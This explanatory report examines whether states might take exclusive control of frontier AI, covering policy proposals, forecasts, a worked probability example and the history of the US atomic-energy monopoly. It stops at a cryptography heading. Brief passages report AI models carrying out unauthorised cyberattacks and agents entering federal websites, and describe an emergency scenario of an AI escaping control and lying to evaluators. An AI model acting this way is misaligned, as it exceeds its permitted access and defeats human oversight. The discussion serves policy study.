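# Government monopoly over advanced AI development

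## What would a government monopoly over advanced AI mean?

Under a government monopoly over advanced AI, only the state, or bodies it authorises to work for it, may lawfully develop AI above a set level. Neither the United States nor China has such a monopoly; companies build almost all of the most capable systems in both countries. The idea circulates as a future scenario in which AI comes to look so dangerous that governments stop funding university research on it, forbid companies and academics to develop it further, and continue the work themselves.

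*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building them. The category changes over time, so a frontier model of 2024 is unremarkable today. Developers train a model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over text and other data. The total number of operations is the model's *training compute*, which largely determines the cost of training. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a state that wanted to control a model would have to control its weights. This is nearly impossible for an *open-weight model*, because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. *AGI*, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and *superintelligence* is AI well beyond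 any human.

The definition depends largely on the words "above a set level", since nobody proposes a state monopoly on simple systems such as spam filters. A law would have to set that level, either by training compute or by what a model can do, and its choice would determine which developers lose the right to build their models.

### Four claims in one scenario

The scenario has four parts: the perceived threat from AI rises, the state takes control of development, this control excludes everyone else, and the state withdraws public money for university AI research as part of the same move. Each can happen without the others, although listing them in order makes each seem to cause the next.

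The sense of threat from AI was high in the United States by late 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The White House nevertheless endorsed self-regulation. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes a commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed on 29 September. The commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Days before the signing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had got into the websites of two federal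 agencies.

Governments can also extend their control over AI for reasons that have little to do with fear of it. In September 2026 Italy's Five Star Movement called for "state-run" AI, saying it wanted to keep public institutions free of Big Tech's influence. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the slogan confuses state intervention with technological sovereignty, meaning data under Italian governance and systems that Italians can verify. Private Italian or European firms could in principle provide that sovereignty. The motive can also be commercial. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that India's government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. In America, Il Foglio quotes Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software contractor Palantir, who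 suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI now talk of government intervention in order to shift their legal liabilities and steady their finances.

Supporters of an outright ban want to bar everyone, including governments, from developing advanced AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* argues for prohibiting research on the path to smarter-than-human AI, and compares this to the existing bans on chemical weapons. On this view, banning one more technology adds little to the power of governments that already regulate a great many things.

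Dean Ball, the main staff author of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, thinks such a ban would turn into a monopoly anyway. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. Somebody would need permission to try, in a "sanctioned venue and institution", and governments would run it. This is a good argument against a ban that is supposed to lift once somebody has demonstrated safety, but it has much less force against a ban without that condition.

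Finally, universities can lose funding even while the government promotes AI. Weeks after an executive order to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration's cap on the overhead costs it pays to research institutions would hurt AI research.

### Who holds which part

People with very different views hold these claims. National-security writers give the fullest support to the argument that the threat calls for state control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. It presents this weakness as the reason for growing calls for government involvement, including a recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". That would be a *centralised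 project*, a single government-directed effort that absorbs or replaces separate companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) comes from a quite different political position and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted by the news aggregator Briefly.

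None of that requires exclusivity, since a government could own OpenAI and still let other firms compete with it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) contains the plainest proposal for excluding everyone else. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on all other such work. A TIME article on the plan states that independent pursuit of AGI would be illegal. The rule would apply to university laboratories as well as companies, although it covers permission to build advanced AI, not research grants.

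Supporters of this plan care that the developer would be a group of states rather than one. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares an international project with one that the United States runs alone. An international project would constrain any single country more and so lower the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. It would also be more bureaucratic, and having more participants could make secrets harder to keep.

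People who use the term "government monopoly" tend to oppose the idea. Dean Ball said in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that government monopolisation of frontier AI could produce "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever was president. Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation, has warned that a monopoly would let a government distort the production of knowledge. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him with approval.

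Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's account comes closest to linking state control with the closing of academic research. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he met administration officials in May 2024 and came away alarmed. He said officials told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics underlying AI. This is one man's recollection of private conversations, and TechCrunch also reported that Altman disputed his description of the administration's meetings. Even if his account is accurate, the officials meant to work closely with two or three chosen companies, a plan that would have excluded start-ups without making the state the developer.

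### The ladder of state control

A government can gain more say over AI in many ways short of a takeover. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes stages of escalation, from visibility through conditional permission and operational integration to outright nationalisation. Exclusive authorisation is another possible stage.

*Visibility* means that the state knows what developers are doing. The standard example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. More recently, the leading American companies have voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, evaluate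 their models. Officials on this rung have no power to stop what developers are doing.

They gain that power through *conditional permission*. A state may require a licence for a large training run, limit a model to approved users, or restrict the release of weights. China already makes developers file and register their models. The clearest US case so far, which involved no licensing law, came in June 2026, when the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over a suspected way around its safeguards.

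With *operational integration*, the state becomes a partner in the company's work, but the company stays private and keeps its other customers. The Cairo Review lists classified development, secure facilities for selected models, and priority access to hardware and electric power. The press reported in June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which illustrates this kind of partnership.

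*Ownership* can range from a small stake to a whole company, and the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control comes with it. Full nationalisation transfers a company or its assets to the state, but governments have lately preferred to buy small stakes. R Street counts a dozen companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel, in which the Trump administration took equity or "golden shares" within about a year. A golden share gives its holder special rights, such as a veto, that are out of proportion to its price. The administration has used its position in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. In AI, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, and Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for 50% of the large companies. Kalash would have the state hold its shares passively, with votes capped or suspended. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* instead describes proposals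 for golden shares that carry a veto when public safety is at risk.

On the last rung, *exclusive authorisation*, the law forbids anyone outside the state's own programme from doing development. The AI example, the MAGIC plan, is still a proposal. The historical example is atomic energy.

Much of the current argument concerns what is usually called soft nationalisation, in which the state does not own a company but controls what it builds, releases or sells. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* dismisses the seizure of laboratories as too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if AGI arrives soon, and points to the many other routes to control. The Cairo Review judges that soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. R Street uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing, while Kalash counts subsidies,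 export controls and dependence on government contracts, and concludes that nationalisation has begun. Kalash's definition would also mean that the nationalisation of most of the defence industry began decades ago.

Government ownership and government monopoly are separate things. Washington owns part of Intel, and Intel's private competitors still make chips. A government could also hold a monopoly while the companies doing the work stayed in private hands. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* notes that private enterprises were integral to uranium enrichment and the lunar module, while the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work. The Cairo Review predicts that American AI companies will end up in a similar position to today's defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. Congress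 could turn that arrangement into a monopoly, without any shares changing hands, by barring anyone who lacked such a contract from training a model above a certain size. A licensing system that granted only one licence would have the same effect.

China's government has more power to compel companies than the US government does, yet it has not seized its AI companies. According to the Cairo Review, it hardly needs to, because it can already steer them through registration rules, computing allocations and party channels. A takeover could also drive away the researchers who make a laboratory valuable.

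### Who builds frontier AI now

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, universities alone made one, and two are listed as "other". The report has no separate category for governments. The largest contributors were OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

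These figures probably overstate the universities' role in advanced AI. The count uses a hand-picked database from the research group Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* explains that a model can qualify by being highly cited or historically significant, even if it is not near the frontier. The change over time is still large. Universities produced the most notable models each year until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). In 2023 they produced 15, against 51 from industry and two from governments.

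Money explains most of this. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In 2024, Princeton announced the purchase of 300 of the best Nvidia chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Stanford HAI concluded that year that no university in the world could build a frontier system that matched industry's.

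A monopoly that began now would displace companies first. The state has almost no frontier models, so it would have to take over the companies' staff and machines or hire the companies as contractors. The monopoly would also displace only the companies within the state's reach. American developers released 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese developers released 30.

Universities would lose little, since the law would mostly forbid them from developing advanced AI, which they already cannot afford to do. They would lose more if the legal threshold were low enough to cover ordinary academic experiments, or if the state also banned the release of weights, which would leave researchers without new models to study. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a threshold set at the cyber capabilities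 of today's best closed models would cover the best open-weight models by mid-2027.

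## Why would a rising sense of threat lead a state to take exclusive control?

The argument that fear of AI leads to a government monopoly has five steps. Each step depends on an assumption that the previous step does not guarantee.

1. Models gain dangerous abilities. They find and exploit software flaws, help people make biological weapons, or speed up the development of better models. The abilities have to be real, and large enough to matter to an army or a terrorist.
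2. Officials come to see frontier models as weapons more than as products. The people who believe this have to be powerful enough to act on it.
3. Private custody starts to look unsafe, because spies could steal the model weights or a rival state could pull ahead. Officials have to think that the government would do better than the companies.
4. Partial controls, such as testing, licences and security rules, fail, or a crisis comes before anyone has set them up. Officials have to blame private development itself, since otherwise they would simply write stricter rules.
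5. The state takes over development and bars everyone else. It needs the legal power, the staff and the computers, and also a reason to think that other developers would remain dangerous once its own programme was running.

Most of the dangerous abilities that might lead a state to take control of AI already exist. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with cyber capabilities doubling every five months. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking skills. The Cairo Review argues that a company that withholds a model for this reason has already conceded the main premise of state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

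Officials have been slower to draw that conclusion, at least in public. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both called for slower development. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the network that the fear was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the companies' responsibility. If they could not make their products safe, he said, they should step aside for people who could. Experts can be alarmed without the government sharing their alarm, though another administration might respond differently.

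### What could set it off

The Cairo Review names four triggers that could push Washington towards operational integration with the companies, or beyond it. The first is a capability threshold, reached when a model is widely recognised as dangerous in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer admits that general release would be unsafe. The second is loss of visibility, where regulators learn of a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently. The third is military dependence, since armed forces that rely on frontier models will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier. The fourth is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, a large offshore loophole in controls on computing power, or evidence that a rival has combined frontier models with its weapons in a way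 that threatens the American lead.

These triggers explain why a state would take more control much better than they explain why that control would be exclusive. If regulators miss a training run, the obvious remedy is mandatory reporting. Armed forces that depend on one company's model have a reason to want a second supplier. Only the capability threshold leads fairly directly to a ban on other developers, because a sufficiently capable model is dangerous whoever has it. The Cairo Review itself reserves outright nationalisation for exceptional conditions, including a catastrophic cyber or biological incident and a capability threshold at or near superintelligence, and expects it only after a crisis or after milder measures have failed.

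The Cairo Review gives slightly different conditions for China, whose government would consider tougher measures if a laboratory became indispensable while resisting state guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if a war over Taiwan seemed imminent. It might also act if American laboratories crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on firms with other priorities, or if Chinese laboratories moved their computing beyond the state's reach. Even then, the Cairo Review expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions to come before any seizure.

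### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made the best-known prediction that Washington would go much further. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and *America's Superintelligence Project* credits the manifesto with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

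Aschenbrenner expected the government to ignore the threat for a long time and then react suddenly. He compared this to the spring of 2020, when the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner thought the government would change course on AI after the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations", perhaps a model that helped novices make bioweapons or hacked critical systems on its own. He expected the mood in Washington to become sombre around 2026 or 2027, and considered the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI laboratories a fairly likely trigger.

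Aschenbrenner also argues that regulation would not be enough. Once AI systems do most AI research, progress could become so fast that the situation changes every week. Somebody might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks such decisions need a chain of command like the one for war, and that careful standards that have to go through a bureaucracy would come too late. He is not confident, though, that a government would make these decisions competently.

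The project he describes in Situational Awareness is looser than its reputation suggests, and he writes that it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization". The laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He expects private companies to sell civilian applications once the most dangerous period has passed, and open models to remain available a couple of years behind the frontier. The monopoly would therefore cover only the most advanced models, and the threshold for those would rise every year.

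Much of the technical part of the forecast has come true. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker's list of successes: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spies target AI companies, traditional software firms are struggling, and AI outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. The political predictions have been much less accurate. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the predictions against events up to May 2026 and found no merger of laboratories, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. The closest match was the Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025 that set the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI-accelerated science. The order used the language of the Manhattan Project but created nothing like its structure. Aschenbrenner had also expected export controls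 to tighten, but the administration scrapped a major chip-export rule in May 2025 and announced that December that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

He may still be right, since his deadline has not passed. His theory also predicts inaction followed by sudden action, so two years of inaction is weak evidence against him. But the record so far suggests that growing AI capability does not automatically lead to a government takeover. The abilities arrived roughly on schedule and the spying that was supposed to alarm Washington occurred, but the government responded mostly with commercial deals.

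### Why the project would have to exclude others

A government can run its own AI project without shutting out private developers, so it needs a separate reason to exclude them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" scenario, in which the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development while trying to stop other countries from advancing. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. In their scenario, the government then races to build systems far smarter than human experts. One possible goal is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a military lead so large that the United States could impose its terms on the rest of the world.

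Barnett and Scher think a successful national project would probably have to prevent unauthorised development, by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. One reason is to limit proliferation. If a model can help terrorists make a biological weapon, the government gains little from guarding its own copy while a start-up is free to train another. A second reason is that absorbing other projects could make the national one faster and lengthen its lead over foreign rivals, leaving more time for safety work. A third is that a company whose AI amounted to a military force would threaten the government's monopoly on violence. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the United States does not keep its government in check by letting companies hold nuclear arsenals.

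Only the argument from proliferation clearly requires a ban. To gain speed, the government could buy companies or outbid them for researchers and chips, and leave the remaining developers alone. To protect its authority, it needs control of the most powerful systems, which it could perhaps get through the right to command several private developers. Barnett and Scher leave the form of the project open, mentioning that the government might simply champion one developer and asking whether one huge project would be better than several within one program.

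They also think the plan is too dangerous to attempt. They list seven ways it could fail, including war with China, an authoritarian power grab, and the accidental creation of AI that nobody can control. They rate the risk of misuse as high under today's light regulation and low under a national project, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. But the risks of war and of permanent bad government rise from medium to high, and the risk of losing control of the AI is high in both cases.

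Whether officials seek exclusive control therefore depends heavily on which threat they come to fear. If they mainly worry about terrorists and criminals, exclusive control is a fairly natural answer. If they mainly worry about China, they may prefer several fast-moving companies. If they conclude that nobody can control the technology, a monopoly does not help them, and they have reason to want the international halt that Barnett and Scher favour. A state could still combine the two policies, because a halt is easier to arrange once one project has absorbed the others.

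### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Company leaders may themselves be making the case for a state takeover. The Cairo Review argues that the more they describe advanced AI as civilisation-scale or close to a weapon, the stronger the case becomes for exceptional state authority over it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all warned of catastrophe when calling for better governance. Amodei has also tied these dangers to the contest between democracies and authoritarian states. Critics can easily use such language against the industry. Ackerman, for example, opens his case for nationalisation with Anthropic's own threshold for when regulators should block a model, about 50 deaths or serious injuries.

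Sacks and Palantir's Alex Karp also blame the industry's rhetoric, but mostly its talk about jobs. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed his 50% public stake, Sacks said he could see why the idea resonated, because AI executives had repeatedly promised massive job losses. Sacks does not believe those losses will happen, and he opposes the public stake. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*, he fears a government in charge of AI would use it for censorship and surveillance.

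Karp said in March 2026 that an industry which took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military would end up nationalised (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a June interview in which he warned that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" and complained about executives who credit AI for layoffs that have other causes. By September he was also talking about danger. *唯有AI國有化 才能承擔最後責任？*, a Taiwanese commentary published by UDN, reports his view that the leading laboratories may need nationalising if the risks and legal liabilities become too large for companies to bear, but points out that he has not explained why liability law, regulation and insurance could not handle those risks.

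Anger about jobs gives politicians a reason to redistribute the profits of AI. Sanders's bill would take half of each large company's stock through a one-time tax and give the public dividends, votes and seats on the board. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could keep competing under it, so the rhetoric that Sacks and Karp complain about mainly helps the case for public ownership. Comparing AI to an atomic bomb helps the case for a government monopoly, because almost nobody thinks private companies should compete to own atomic bombs.

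The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett compare AI to nuclear technology. Khanna (2026) sets out their argument in *Who should own AI?* before disagreeing with it. Because nuclear technology can supply clean energy or destroy cities, governments everywhere keep it under state control and bind themselves with treaties. AI could likewise do a great deal of good, or help someone attack a power grid or design a lethal pathogen. If the risks are comparable, perhaps governments should treat AI similarly. Baig and Annett also have reasons for nationalising parts of the industry that would hold even if the nuclear comparison failed, such as the political power of a few companies and the public research behind those companies' products.

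Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison completely. According to the Cairo Review, he replied that Nvidia's processors go into video games, logistics and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang sells the chips, so he has an interest in the answer. His reply is a good argument against treating every processor as a munition, but the fact that a graphics card is harmless is little evidence that a model trained on many thousands of them is harmless too.

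Khanna offers a better objection, that AI is harder to contain than uranium. Uranium is a physical substance, so a government can fence a reactor, guard an enrichment plant and send inspectors. AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread across universities, public repositories and national borders. Dubach makes much the same point about the Manhattan Project, which could remain exclusive because a bomb required uranium-235 or plutonium-239 and states could control both. By contrast, anyone who steals model weights can copy them without limit.

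This objection is close to decisive for models that people have already downloaded, but much weaker for the next frontier model, because training one still takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are physical, expensive and hard to hide. A state might therefore be able to keep new training to itself even if it could not recall models already released. Khanna grants that the analogy "holds some water" for the most capable models, though he expects nationalised laboratories to be slower and less inventive.

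Even if the analogy with nuclear weapons holds, it supports only a partial monopoly. As Situational Awareness points out, governments reserved nuclear weapons for themselves while private companies built a civilian nuclear industry. Companies also help to develop components for the weapons, although they are not allowed to possess a finished one. The equivalent for AI would be a state monopoly on the most dangerous systems and licences for the others. However, a power station is easy to tell from a bomb, whereas a model that repairs a company's software can also find ways to break into it. A government that could not separate the two uses would have to choose between a monopoly that covered many harmless uses and one that left some dangerous capabilities in private hands.

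### Whether lesser controls would be enough

A government can probably get what it wants without a takeover, which is the main reason to doubt that one will happen. It can license training runs, restrict access, place inspectors inside laboratories and insist on board seats, and it can tighten these measures as its worries grow. Owning the companies would add fairly little to this control, and consolidating them would remove the competition that many American policymakers credit for the country's lead.

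A takeover would also be complicated. Frontier developers have cloud contracts, chip orders, energy deals and millions of customers, and some are divisions of much larger companies. The Cairo Review predicts disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust law and the constitution, none of which a court could settle quickly. It therefore describes an arrangement like the defence industry's as more likely. Kalash also considers seizure improbable in most democracies, and Altman has said that a government project "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

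All of this assumes that officials have time to try one measure after another. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three emergencies that might not give them that time: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the loss-of-control scenario, one generation of AI speeds up a company's research two to three times, and the next speeds it up about tenfold. The company's evaluators doubt that they could tell if the model were lying. Some worried employees want to alert the government but do not know whom to contact.

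Wasil and colleagues propose mostly modest remedies, such as a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, auditors inside the companies, written response plans and regular drills. These have to be in place before an emergency. Fist and colleagues likewise consider their own plan for slowing dangerous research impossible to carry out without preparation. They also worry that a political backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

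A fast crisis weakens the case for relying on lesser controls, but it weakens the case for a sudden takeover even more. A government without a working hotline is not prepared to run a frontier laboratory at short notice, but within days it can order a training run stopped or access to a model cut off. In June 2026, officials secured restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 without owning any part of the company. The Cairo Review describes the decision process as improvised between cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House. The process was quick, though Anthropic disputed the need for the restrictions.

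Stolen weights are an especially poor reason to nationalise in a hurry, because seizing the company would not recover the stolen copy. Better security would protect the next model, and Aschenbrenner reasonably argues that private companies could not withstand all-out Chinese espionage alone. He thinks this would take extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, secure buildings and physical defence of the data centres. But the government could provide much of this to companies that stayed private, as it already does for firms that build secret aircraft.

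A state takeover seems more likely in the months after a crisis, when officials have to explain what happened and promise to prevent a repeat. If one careless company caused the disaster, they could punish or seize only that company. Exclusive control becomes a serious option if several developers are about to reach the same dangerous capability and no inspection regime seems able to restrain them all. That situation is possible, given how closely the leading companies follow one another, but it requires much more than a general sense that AI is dangerous.

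### Multiplying the steps

A scenario with several steps is less likely than any one of them, and people easily forget this when the steps make a good story. The numbers here are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the government recognises a severe threat. If it does, there is a 0.4 chance that it takes operational control of frontier development. If it takes control, there is a 0.3 chance that it excludes all other developers, and if it does that, there is a 0.3 chance that it cuts university funding for the same reason. The probability of the whole scenario is

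0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0288, or about 3%.

Without the cut in university funding, it is 9.6%. The table changes the assumptions, again with invented values.

| Assumption | Threat recognised | State takes control | Others excluded | University funding cut | Whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.9% |
| Everyone agrees on the threat | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.6% |
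| Lesser controls are usually enough | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| Exclusion looks impractical | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0% |
| A crisis discredits private development | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 11.5% |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so the smallest factor has the most room to raise it. With the starting values, certainty about the threat adds less than one percentage point, while certainty about either exclusion or the funding cut would raise the result to 9.6%. If lesser controls are usually enough, the chance that the state takes control matters most, and making it certain would raise the result from 0.7% to 7.2%. After a crisis that discredits private development, the link to university funding becomes the smallest factor, and making it certain would raise the result from 11.5% to 38%. More evidence that AI is dangerous therefore changes the prediction little unless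 it also changes what officials would do about the danger.

Multiplying the numbers is valid only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A crisis frightening enough to make the government seize control would probably also make it more willing to exclude others, so both numbers are higher in the last row.

The product also omits every route to state control that does not start with a threat. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose one such route in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Investors could plausibly turn away, since Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029. But a government that had rescued a failing company would have no obvious reason to outlaw its healthy competitors.

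## What happened when states took control of dangerous research before?

The US government has tried to control dangerous research several times since 1945, and its record gives little support to the idea that a state that takes over a field stops funding university research in it. The government kept nearly everything in nuclear energy for itself, but gave physicists more money than they had ever had. In cryptography, the science of codes, it tried to restrict academic publishing and failed. Research on dangerous viruses is the one field where it withdrew academic funding out of fear, but it did not take over that work and left privately funded laboratories free to continue.

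### Nuclear energy

In 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and Congress feared that others would learn how to build one. The government already owned the reactors, the enrichment plants and most of the important knowledge, because the army had developed the bomb in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project. Congress transferred all of this to a new five-member civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over as regulator, calls the result a "virtual Government monopoly".

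The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission became the owner of all such material in the country, including any that private individuals produced later, and had to compensate anyone whose property it took. It also became the only lawful owner of the plants that produced the material, except for research facilities that could not make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress set this threshold high enough for university laboratories to keep working, and an AI monopoly would need a similar one.

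The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) restated the rule that nobody could possess or transfer fissionable material "except as authorized by the Commission", meaning the Atomic Energy Commission.

Congress controlled information as well as material. It created a category, *Restricted Data*, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Information in this category was secret from the moment it existed, even if the person who produced it had never worked for the government or seen a government document. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death. Nuclear weapons are the only technology for which Congress has restricted information this severely. Whether the category could cover AI is a separate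 legal question.

The U.S. Congress's *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* closed off the remaining commercial route through its patent rules. It barred new patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. An invention that also had other uses could still receive a patent, but its owner could not enforce it against anyone using the invention to produce fissionable material.

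The same Act directed the Commission to support research outside the government through contracts, grants and loans. In 1953, when the monopoly was still complete, the Commission's research division supported more than 400 scientists doing physics in its own facilities, and more than 900 scientists and graduate students in universities and other outside institutions. The outside physics programme had 63 projects at 41 institutions, and the navy's research office ran more. Even some of the Commission's own laboratories had academic managers, such as the University of California, which ran the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory.

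Brown Alumni Magazine's *An illustrated research timeline* (2025) puts federal research support at essentially zero before the Second World War and at $60 billion for universities in 2023, across all fields. Piore's *Physics funding* describes fifty years in which government money for research went from negligible to dominant. Piore had been chief scientist of the navy's research office, which paid for much of the early growth. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to fund basic research, and the NSF's budget grew from $3.5 million in 1952 to $134 million in 1959. By the start of the 1970s, American universities were producing about 1,600 new physics PhDs a year, according to Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*.

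The monopoly and the growth had a common cause, so these figures don't show that one led to the other. The government believed that physics decided wars, and therefore wanted a large supply of trained physicists. Universities also received the smaller part of the Commission's money. In 1968 about three quarters of the costs of its physical research programme went to laboratories that it owned, according to the Atomic Energy Commission. But the growth figures count strongly against the assumption that a government that fears a technology will defund the people who study it. The number of new physics PhDs did fall to about 1,000 a year in the 1970s, but this was because of a shortage of jobs, not because anyone had decided that physics was too dangerous to teach.

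Physicists lost some of their independence when they accepted government money, because a government that funds most of a field can exclude individual scientists without banning any research. From 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission required its student fellows to pass an FBI investigation, even those who would never see a secret document. In 1954 it revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

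The monopoly held inside the United States, where no company or private person built a bomb, but it was much less effective against foreign governments. The Soviet Union, the rival Congress was worried about, tested a bomb in August 1949, only three years after the Act, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain followed in 1952.

Competition with the Soviet Union also helped end the civilian part of the monopoly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Cold War concerns first held back commercial nuclear power, but by 1954 they had led officials to reverse course. Officials had come to think that the United States would lose prestige and influence if another country led in peaceful uses of the atom, and they wanted private industry to help. The agency's *History* notes that the 1954 Atomic Energy Act made commercial nuclear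 power possible for the first time. The Act also gave the Atomic Energy Commission the awkward task of both promoting the industry and regulating its safety.

The government opened nuclear technology to companies gradually. After excluding them completely for eight years, it let them own reactors under licence from 1954, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. The Commission had declassified most of its literature on reactor technology by 1955. Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964 and required it for power reactors from the middle of 1973. The government has kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons throughout.

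### Cryptography

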